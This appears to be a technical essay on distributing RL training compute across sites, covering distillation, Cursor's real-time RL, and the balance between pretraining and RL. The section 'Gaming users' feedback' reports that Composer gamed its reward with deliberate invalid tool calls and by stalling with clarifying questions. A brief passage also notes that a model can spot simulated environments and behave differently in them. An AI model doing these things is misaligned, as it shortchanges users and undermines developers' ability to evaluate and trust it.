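The specialists can train independently, which matters more for spreading RL across sites than where the teachers do their scoring. Suppose a developer has 12,000 GPUs and ten domains that need equal amounts of RL. One mixed run at the baseline would need a single cluster of 2,000 GPUs for its learner, while ten separate runs of 1,200 GPUs each would need ten clusters of 200.

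The runs exchange nothing until they finish. A finished specialist with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, takes up about 800 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. The developer sends it once, which takes 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

Each of the ten runs could fit in a 1,200-GPU data center and use fully on-policy RL, so this kind of dispersal doesn't depend on a high g or on tolerance for stale rollouts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes fully on-policy RL, which Nvidia chose for its stability and accuracy, but Nvidia trained the domains in sequence. Domains also differ in size. If RL for coding agents took half of the compute, that run alone would need 6,000 GPUs.

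Ma and colleagues, some of whom work at Xiaomi, also point to practical advantages. Each team can choose its own algorithm and settings, and if one run fails, only that run has to restart.

After the specialists are trained, distillation needs one learner for the whole model, but it is a small part of the work. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, RL for the three specialists used about 500,000 rollouts. Distillation reached the specialists' level in instruction following after about 25,000 rollouts in that domain, and in software engineering after about 30,000. Given their mix of tasks, that comes to roughly 100,000 distillation rollouts across all domains.

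If all these rollouts were equally long and the specialists' RL had the baseline's proportions, distillation would account for 10% of the accelerator time. Generation's share of the whole process would be 0.81, close to the baseline's 0.83. A developer without a big enough cluster for the distillation learner could run that stage on half the GPUs, and the whole schedule would be only about a tenth longer.

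Large developers use distillation after RL, so it adds a stage with a lower g without removing the generation-heavy stage before it. Beam's main RL jobs produced more than 80 million rollouts, while all of its post-training, including preparatory runs and distillation, produced more than 100 million. DeepSeek also used RL, in the form of GRPO, to train its specialists.

The cycle can also repeat. Ma and colleagues again used RL to train new math and instruction-following specialists, this time starting from their merged model, and then distilled them. This raised the merged model's score from 0.94 to 0.99.

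### When distillation fails

A stronger teacher can make a student worse. When Ma and colleagues used their own math specialist as the teacher, the student's score on AIME 2026 rose from 54.5% to 65.3%. When they replaced the specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable model, the student scored 51.6%, lower than before distillation. When they used the large model's 64 most likely tokens instead of single-token scores, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the student solved almost no problems.

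The initial divergence from the student was about five times as high for the large teacher as for the specialist. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with two 4-billion-weight teachers that scored about the same on math tests. The teacher whose most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's produced the better student. When the overlap is low, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's rollouts before distillation can help.

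The teacher also needs capabilities that the student lacks. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-weight model that RL had improved and distilled into it from a teacher that was the same model before RL. The student lost all its gains. When they instead used a 7-billion-weight teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level as in the first experiment. The larger teacher's higher score didn't help because that teacher lacked what the student had learned from RL.

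*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether students improve because the teacher's answers are correct. Teachers with additional post-training improved their students even on problem sets where the teacher had failed every problem. Teachers trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help, even on problems the teachers always solved. These results support the view that the useful signal comes from training the student hasn't had. In the experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues, the teachers' extra training was RL.

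On-policy distillation transfers skills better than facts. In artificial tasks designed to separate the two, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found that students learned a new procedure with over 95% accuracy but never exceeded about 30% on problems that required facts only the teacher knew. A student is unlikely to write a fact it has never seen, so its rollouts rarely contain that fact for the teacher's scores to reinforce.

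When a student learns from several teachers, some skills may not transfer. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports such cases among specialists with different kinds of training, and finds that the student's starting weights strongly affected how much of their skill it recovered. Developers can therefore train specialists at different sites, but should start them from the same checkpoint and keep them from drifting too far apart. They can't expect good results from merging arbitrary strong models.

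Long tasks are the least certain case for on-policy distillation. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the quality of the teacher's scores declined further into a rollout, and that instability began in the later tokens and spread backward. Once the student's output has drifted far enough, the teacher is scoring text very unlike what it would have written. Li, Zuo and colleagues doubt that the method can scale to long agent tasks in its current form. Beam is evidence against the strongest version of that doubt, since Reflection distilled agent tasks with contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. But Beam's two experts were closely related to the student, which had already trained on their rollouts.

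### A model as its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student with extra information, such as a reference solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. If a coding model fails a test, for example, the same model might identify the mistake when its prompt includes the error message. The probabilities it then assigns to the original attempt can serve as scores for training the student to act as though it had the extra information.

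*Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a two-stage method. The developer first trains a teacher using reference solutions, then freezes it and distills it into a fresh copy of the original model. Neither model sees the solutions during the second stage.

Developers also use a frozen copy of the student as a teacher to prevent damage. In MiMo-V2.5, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), this copy teaches alongside the specialists, on prompts where they might make the student worse. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports an experiment in which distillation taught a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model to reason more briefly without reducing its performance. Shorter reasoning makes later rollouts shorter, which reduces the compute needed for both generation and learning.

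Self-distillation could reduce the amount of RL more than merging does, because it doesn't need an RL-trained teacher. Training would then have the proportions of the distillation run above, with g at about 0.60. If the teacher changes along with the student, the scoring sites need the same weight updates as the generators. But the method only works if there is information that makes the teacher better than the student. For a problem with no known solution and no feedback beyond pass or fail, the developer still has to use RL to search for a successful attempt.

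## Learning from deployed use

Users often give feedback on a model's output without being asked. A programmer who keeps or undoes an assistant's edit has in effect scored it. If the model's developer records these reactions, ordinary traffic becomes RL data, with the request as the prompt, the model's answer as the rollout, and the user's reaction as the reward.

Cursor first did this with Tab, its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

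0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Each training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, because Cursor had to put new weights in front of users before it could collect on-policy data.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, and called it real-time RL. One cycle, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, goes as follows:

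1. Cursor serves a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
3. The learner updates the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

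The whole cycle takes about five hours. It is attractive mainly because it learns from real use, and simulated environments reproduce a user's computer much better than they reproduce the user. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and then behaves differently.

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on a model that had already been through simulated RL. Cursor gives no sample sizes and doesn't say how many cycles the gains took, so they are hard to compare with what the same compute would have achieved in simulation.

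The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. User feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch even with fresh data. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make learning harder still and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Keeping the data on-policy also slows training, and Cassano said the GPUs used for real-time RL sit idle for long periods. If each cycle produces one update, a thousand updates would take 208 days. At ten minutes per step, a typical pace for Composer 2's simulated run, they would take about a week.

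Real-time RL also can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one. In simulation, a developer can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, and a failed attempt wastes only some GPU time. A user sees just one attempt, and a strange one is a bad experience. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Dzhulgakov called real-time RL the "cherry on top", though Cassano hoped it would eventually play a larger role.

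### Gaming users' feedback

Composer learned ways to raise its reward without helping users. At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

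Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in real-time RL than in simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That is plausible for broken tool calls, but an agent that asks too many questions may annoy its users only slightly, and no one will catch it without tracking the right statistic. Testing each version before release lengthens every training cycle, but skipping the tests would expose customers to whatever the model had just learned.

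### Who pays for generation

In simulated RL, the developer pays to generate every rollout. In real-time RL, the developer has to answer its customers' requests anyway, so generation adds no cost. Almost all the added compute goes to learning, so g for that compute is close to zero. The earlier rule that a run can be 1/(1−g) times the size of the learner's cluster would then leave nothing to disperse, but the rollouts come from a serving fleet that may already be spread over several continents.

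The rule fails here because it treats generation as work the developer adds for training. With real-time RL, the practical question is whether the learner fits in one cluster.

Cursor hasn't disclosed how large its learner is, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose each update uses 3 billion tokens and the model has 32 billion active weights, as Composer 2 does. (Composer 2.5 is the same size, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article.) At six operations per active weight per token, an update takes about 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly its rate at the baseline's 30% utilization, would need about 530 hours. Finishing the update in a five-hour cycle would take about 107 GPUs working throughout.

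Memory probably sets a higher minimum. Training with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weights, gradients, master copy and two running averages. A model with 1.04 trillion weights needs 16.6 terabytes, or about 210 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Those GPUs would finish the update in two and a half hours and could do other training for the rest of the cycle. Either way, the learner needs far fewer GPUs than the 1,920 that Reflection used for Beam's learner.

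Generating the same 3 billion tokens would take about 1,070 GPU-hours at the baseline utilization of 0.05. g is 0.67 if that time is counted and zero if it is not, although the hardware does the same work either way. The developer may also serve many tokens that it never trains on. If it trained on only one served token in a hundred, training would add half a percent to the GPU time spent on serving.

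The links between sites are fast enough. Three billion tokens at four bytes each are 12 gigabytes, which take about ten seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. Cursor sends the new weights back with the same technology it used for Composer 2's simulated run. Real-time updates are large steps, so they may change more weights than usual, but sending even a full copy would take less than 5% of the cycle.

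Serving also avoids most of the idle time that on-policy learning normally causes, because the fleet keeps answering customers while the learner works and only the learner has to wait.

### What would make the learner larger

More frequent updates need a larger learner only if each update uses as much data as before. The table extends the same illustration and ignores the minimum learner size set by memory.

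| Change | Tokens per update | Time between updates | GPUs needed for learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 billion | 5 hours | 107 |
| Hourly updates, same tokens per day | 0.6 billion | 1 hour | 107 |
| Hourly updates, same tokens per update | 3 billion | 1 hour | 530 |
| 100 times as many tokens | 300 billion | 5 hours | about 10,700 |
| 100 times as many tokens, every hour | 300 billion | 1 hour | about 53,000 |

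A hundredfold increase is plausible, since Jackson and colleagues discuss inference volume growing by a factor of 10 to 100. The learner would then need about as many GPUs as Beam's entire RL run. At the baseline utilizations, serving those tokens would take twice as many GPUs as the learner, so a company with that much traffic would already own many GPUs, though not necessarily in one place.

If serving became as efficient as learning, however, training on a token would take three times as much GPU time as generating it, and a company that trained on all its traffic would need a learner three times the size of its serving fleet. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that inference has already overtaken training as the main use of compute for language models, so a large laboratory would need a very large cluster for this.

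But developers have little reason to train on all their traffic. Random noise in an update shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so a hundred times as much data makes the update only ten times as precise. Much of the traffic is also uninformative. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a user's reply may give no reliable basis for a lasting change, or may call for several changes that each apply only in certain situations. A developer can train on only the useful sessions.

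Training separate weights for each customer would increase total learning without requiring a bigger cluster. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. Amazon's cloud division already lets companies build private variants of its Nova models, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), though this doesn't imply that the variants are continually updated. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that the cost of continual learning grows with a model's generality, which would favor many specialized models over one that learns everything. Baseten runs models for other companies, so it would benefit from that outcome.

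Suppose a thousand customers each had their own version of the model. If they shared the original 3 billion tokens, each version would get 3 million per cycle, probably too few for such a noisy reward. If each version needed its own 3 billion tokens, they would need about 107,000 GPUs in total, but these would be split among a thousand learners that never exchange data, and each learner could be in a different city. Serving the versions would be the harder problem, because a thousand full copies of the weights would take a lot of memory and requests from different customers couldn't share a fetch of the weights. LoRA adapters would avoid most of this, because all the customers would share the original weights.

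### Slow feedback and private data

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. The feedback would be rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging a finished piece of work. Three billion tokens contain 300,000 user reactions if a typical session uses 10,000 tokens, but only 3,000 if it uses a million.

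Longer tasks also limit how short the cycle can be. If an agent works for eight hours and its user reviews the result the next morning, the developer can't have both on-policy data and a five-hour cycle. Cassano said that Cursor is shortening its cycle for now but will have to lengthen it as tasks get longer. The other option is to train on older rollouts and correct for their age, which Cursor has so far avoided in real-time RL.

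Limits on user data could do more to change where learning happens. When a customer forbids training on its code, the learner can't use those sessions. In July 2026, the makers of Grok Build, then a coding tool separate from Cursor, turned off data retention by default and said they were deleting all the coding data they had kept, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX has since given the name to Cursor. Data use can also raise concerns inside a single corporate group. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* (October 2026) describes a concern that arose while SpaceX was still buying Cursor.

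If a rule required data to stay in one country, a central learner elsewhere couldn't use the sessions directly. The developer could leave that country's data out, train a separate version there, or let learners in several countries exchange updates occasionally, as in DiLoCo. The last two options would make learning more dispersed than it is now, but less efficient. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem that the company training a model usually can't access the environments where customers use it. Its method extracts lessons from deployed sessions and trains them into the weights by on-policy distillation. This distillation requires the model to generate new text during training, so the developer has to pay for generation again.

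### Other deployments

Tencent avoids extra rollouts by training on what users write. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a code-completion system that records the text before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats the code now in the gap as the right answer. A second language model trims this code to a suitable length, and the completion model learns to produce it. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Because the training targets come from logs, almost all the added work is learning, apart from the trimming and checking.

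Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, generates new rollouts even though it has plenty of traffic. In *AIGQ*, Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model to suggest searches on the app's home page. Every day, Taobao retrains a separate click-prediction model on the latest user logs, then uses its predictions as part of the reward for another round of RL. The language model writes eight new responses for each input, so GRPO-style comparisons still work. This kind of continual learning is ordinary generation-heavy RL with a reward that changes daily. If Taobao discarded no rollouts, g would be 0.67 at the baseline utilizations. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate.

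Other work is further from real use. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced Cursor's Tab method with open-source software. Since each request gets only one response, RLinf replaced GRPO with a version of PPO that has no critic. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, outscoring a 32-billion-weight model in the same family. But another language model simulated the users and also graded the final test, so the result shows little about real feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* used real conversations, though from a public collection. It used self-distillation, giving the teacher the user's next message as extra information, and improved alignment and instruction-following without a separate reward model.

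No frontier laboratory appears to have disclosed a system that continually updates its main model's weights from live use. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems don't change their weights while in use. One reason for caution, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, is that if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says large developers usually update their models in separate rounds of collecting feedback, training, testing and release. It adds that developers disclose little about how often the models change.

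SpaceX comes closest to being an exception. Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2 during its public beta, and the retailer Basenor inferred from this, in its blog post *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, that the model was learning from use. Weekly releases don't require learning from use, and the post cites no disclosed method. SpaceX has also owned Cursor since August, and Cursor has the experience to run real-time RL on a frontier model. Cursor presented Grok 4.6, released that month, as an early example of what the two companies could build together, but did not say that the model learns from live traffic.

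## A shift of compute back to pretraining

The values of g so far describe only the RL stage. RL starts from a pretrained model, either the developer's own or another company's, and pretraining on existing text requires no generation. The more compute a developer uses for pretraining, the less it matters how well RL can run across many sites.

### The tightly coupled share of a whole training run

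Let p be the fraction of a model's total accelerator time that goes to pretraining. If pretraining and the learner's part of RL are both tightly coupled, the tightly coupled share of the whole is

c = p + (1 − p)(1 − g)

With g at 0.8, c is 0.36 when p is 0.2 and 0.60 when p is 0.5. The table extends this illustration with the same g.

| RL time relative to pretraining | Total relative to pretraining alone | p | c | Share of the largest tightly coupled job |
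| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The last column assumes that the developer pretrains its next model while running RL on the current one. These jobs train different models, so they can run in different cities, and the developer sends the pretrained weights between them once. With p at 0.5, the developer's fleet can be twice the size of its largest cluster.

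A developer could instead use every GPU for pretraining for a few months and then for RL. The whole fleet would have to be in one place for pretraining, and the developer would gain nothing by moving the RL elsewhere afterward.

The amount of generation can stay the same even if p rises. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 GPUs for pretraining and 50,000 for RL, of which 40,000 generate. If it quadruples pretraining and keeps RL the same size, p rises to 0.8 and generation falls from 40% of the fleet to 16%, but 40,000 GPUs are still generating. More importantly, the developer now has a site with 200,000 GPUs, which could hold the whole RL run between pretraining runs.

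### How the split has moved

RL began as a small part of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That makes p about 0.96. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the bars for Grok 4's pretraining and RL were about equal. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 paper, and estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Cursor reported in February 2026 that post-training Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, had used more compute than pretraining its base model.

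Other developers put far less into post-training relative to pretraining. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much on post-training as on pretraining. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro below 5% at launch and believed that Gemini 3's share was larger but still small compared with other labs. These are outside estimates, and post-training includes more than RL.

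Equal bars for pretraining and RL on a chart like xAI's could mean equal GPU time or equal operations. If the bars show GPU time, p is 0.5 and c is 0.60. If they show operations, RL would take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as pretraining, because at the baseline utilizations an RL run performs about 9% of the operations its chips are capable of, while pretraining performs 30%. In that case, p would be 0.23 and c would be 0.38.

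Reusing a base model also complicates the accounting. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its flagship models improved through post-training alone. The pretraining for each new flagship was already done, so nearly all the new compute could go to post-training. But OpenAI was still pretraining other models, including the much larger GPT-4.5.

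A shortage of GPUs was one reason for the pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, considers a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the earlier trend. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and the run would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. RL offered comparable gains with much less compute. Josh You expected the first new run of that size in 2027, because companies were building larger data centers and the post-training gains that needed little compute were running out.

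OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again before then. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. If x_t is the token that actually comes at position t and h_t is the text before it, the loss over n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log π(x_t | h_t)

A lower loss means the model gave the actual text a higher probability. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so many writers use "loss" and "perplexity" interchangeably.

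*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that the steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. This supports the account that OpenAI had improved its models mainly through RL and then returned to pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the data as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still has room to improve.

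Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show that p has risen. Better data and algorithms can lower the loss without more compute, and RL may have grown just as fast. No large American lab has published how its 2026 models split compute between pretraining and RL. Given Grok 4 and the growth in both since then, a p of about one half is a reasonable guess for a frontier model, but values between 0.2 and 0.8 would fit the evidence.

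Cursor is more clearly moving back toward pretraining. It built Composer 2 on another company's open model, but the model it is now training with SpaceXAI needs full pretraining.

### Final runs and experiments

These values of p describe the final training run for a released model, and such runs use a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For slightly later periods, they estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

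Separate experiments exchange no data while they run, though each may be tightly coupled internally. A developer with ten medium-sized data centers can therefore run different experiments in each, whether pretraining or RL. Scattered GPUs would be useful even if p were close to 1.

Final runs still determine how big the largest site has to be, because they use many GPUs at once. If they account for 10% of a year's research compute but all happen in three months, they use 40% of the research fleet during those months. The spending data also come mostly from before RL became a large part of training, so they don't show how much of today's experimentation is RL.

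### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

If RL becomes a bad use of additional compute, developers will stop increasing RL compute, and p could rise. Ord's argument that this will happen begins with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME problems against compute on a logarithmic scale. One varies the compute the model uses to reason when it answers, and the other varies the compute used for its RL training.

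Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised accuracy about half as much, so Ord estimates that the same 60-point gain would take 10,000 times the RL compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by R gives about the same benefit as multiplying inference compute by √R.

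Ord checks this against later models. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and o3 rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. On another graph, o3 does as well as o1 with about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts for ten times as much RL. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar, although OpenAI hasn't said how much more RL GPT-5 received.

Scaling RL was worthwhile despite these returns because it started with so little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. That tenfold increase improves the model about as much as tripling the length of its reasoning, which would triple the compute needed for every answer. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the next tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a factor of 5.5.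 Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL, and then no more gains for so little extra compute.

By this accounting, pretraining needs a much smaller increase in compute than RL to produce a comparable gain. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier research suggests that a comparable gain from inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, so by the square-root rule it would take about a million times as much RL compute. This estimate combines two rough rules from different kinds of experiment, and Ord calls it an educated guess.

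Ord offers an explanation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Late in pretraining, each token still gives the model around 3 bits of new information. A rollout graded only as pass or fail gives at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the two results are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, it gives an average of 0.08 bits. If a rollout has 10,000 tokens, RL therefore provides at most 1/30,000 as much information per token as pretraining, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

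These are upper limits on what the model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that some bits are worth far more than others. For example, whether a program works is more useful to know than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Dense scores, such as those in on-policy distillation, also avoid the one-bit limit. Ord guesses that RL can greatly improve a model in the areas it covers but helps less than pretraining in all other areas.

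### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often a cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. But RL also lets models complete tasks that no amount of inference would have let them complete before. So the square-root rule describes a trade-off only within a certain range, and developers can't always replace RL with longer reasoning.

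Epoch AI also thinks the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. It comes from a few points on OpenAI's graphs, and the slope depends on the training method. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the cost, and it has probably found better methods and tasks since then. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI also doubled its slope, a 100-fold increase in RL would match a 100-fold increase in inference. But those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that the slope can change.

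ScaleRL supports parts of both arguments. Its largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-weight model, and a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely, so developers can find out fairly early whether more RL will be worthwhile. The fitted steepness B was about 2, which makes the S-shaped curve level off sooner than in the earlier illustration, where B was 1. With B at 2, a run that has made half its possible gain reaches 90% of that gain with three times the compute and 99% with ten times. Beyond that point, more RL on the same tasks is nearly useless, which is a worse result than Ord's straight line would give.

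Developers can raise the ceiling, however. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling on the held-out problems from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it but slowed early progress. Raising the reasoning limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 also lengthens rollouts, so one way to get more from RL is to do more generation.

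A larger base model also helped. Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active weights, outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute. This suggests that pretraining and RL complement each other. A developer that has reached the flat part of the curve can pretrain a better model and then do more RL on it, so p might rise for one generation and fall in the next.

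OpenAI's models followed a similar path. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5, with a lower loss but no comparable RL, scored 137. RL was clearly the better use of compute at that time, but this is weak evidence about late 2026, when RL is no longer so small.

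Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and concluded that most further gains would come from inference during use, which doesn't imply a return to pretraining. If pretraining and RL now grow at the same rate, p doesn't change.

### Generating text during pretraining

The formula for c counts all of pretraining as tightly coupled, but some pretraining compute may go to generation. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories keep rollouts from earlier runs and use them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. Developers also have models write new training text. This text doesn't have to come from the newest weights, so any site can produce it weeks in advance.

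At the baseline utilizations, generating a token takes twice as much GPU time as training on it once, if both models are the same size. If a model wrote a quarter of the pretraining text and the developer used each token once, generation would take a third of the total GPU time. A developer that reused text from earlier runs would need less GPU time for generation.

A more radical change would be to use RL itself as a pretraining method. At chosen points in an ordinary document, the model writes some reasoning, z, before predicting the next token, x. The reward is the amount by which the reasoning helped:

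r = log π(x | h, z) − log π(x | h)

where h is the document so far. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69. No one has to write tasks or tests, because the document supplies the answers.

Even occasional reasoning would require a lot of time for generation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts of 100 tokens each at one position in every thousand. It would generate only 0.8 tokens for each token of text, but at the baseline utilizations, generation would take 32 units of time, or 47% of the total, compared with 16 for learning from the generated tokens and 20 for ordinary pretraining.

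This work would be harder to send to distant sites than ordinary RL. Rounding hides most weight changes only at low learning rates, and pretraining often uses a rate around 0.0003, a hundred times the RL rate in the PULSE example. By the same calculation, a single step could change the rounded value of weights as large as 0.08, which includes most of the model. If pretraining updated the weights every five seconds, a full 4-bit copy of a Kimi-sized model sent at 10 gigabits per second would arrive about 80 updates late. Each of those updates would also be much larger than an RL update.

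Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, so this kind of reasoning would be easiest to spread across sites then. Earlier in the run, the generators would need very fast links to the learner or would have to be at the same site.

### Splitting pretraining across sites

A developer can also spread pretraining itself across many sites if it builds the network to connect them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern and midwestern United States. Each site would be next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect the sites in a ring.

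The run would train a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. It would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 100 times as many as Grok 4's training, and take about 100 days. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites sum their gradients before any site starts the next batch, so the result is the same as in ordinary pretraining.

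The timing works as follows:

1. A batch can contain about 1.1 billion tokens before making it larger brings little benefit. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, each update has to take less than about 4.8 seconds.
3. If exchanging gradients is to add no more than 5% to the run, each exchange has to take less than about a quarter of a second.
4. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber, which leaves enough time to send the data.
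5. Sending the gradients in the remaining time takes 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites.

That is 600,000 times the capacity of the 10-gigabit link assumed for RL, and 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost only $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. So pretraining can be spread across sites only with a purpose-built network, while RL can run over ordinary rented connections.

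DiLoCo, which the first section mentioned as a way to split a learner, needs far less bandwidth. Every site starts from the same weights, θ, and takes H steps on its own data. Site m ends with weights θ_m. The sites then average their total changes,

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_m − θ)

where M is the number of sites, and use Δ as if it were a gradient step on the shared weights. Momentum from earlier rounds smooths this step, and all the sites continue from the result.

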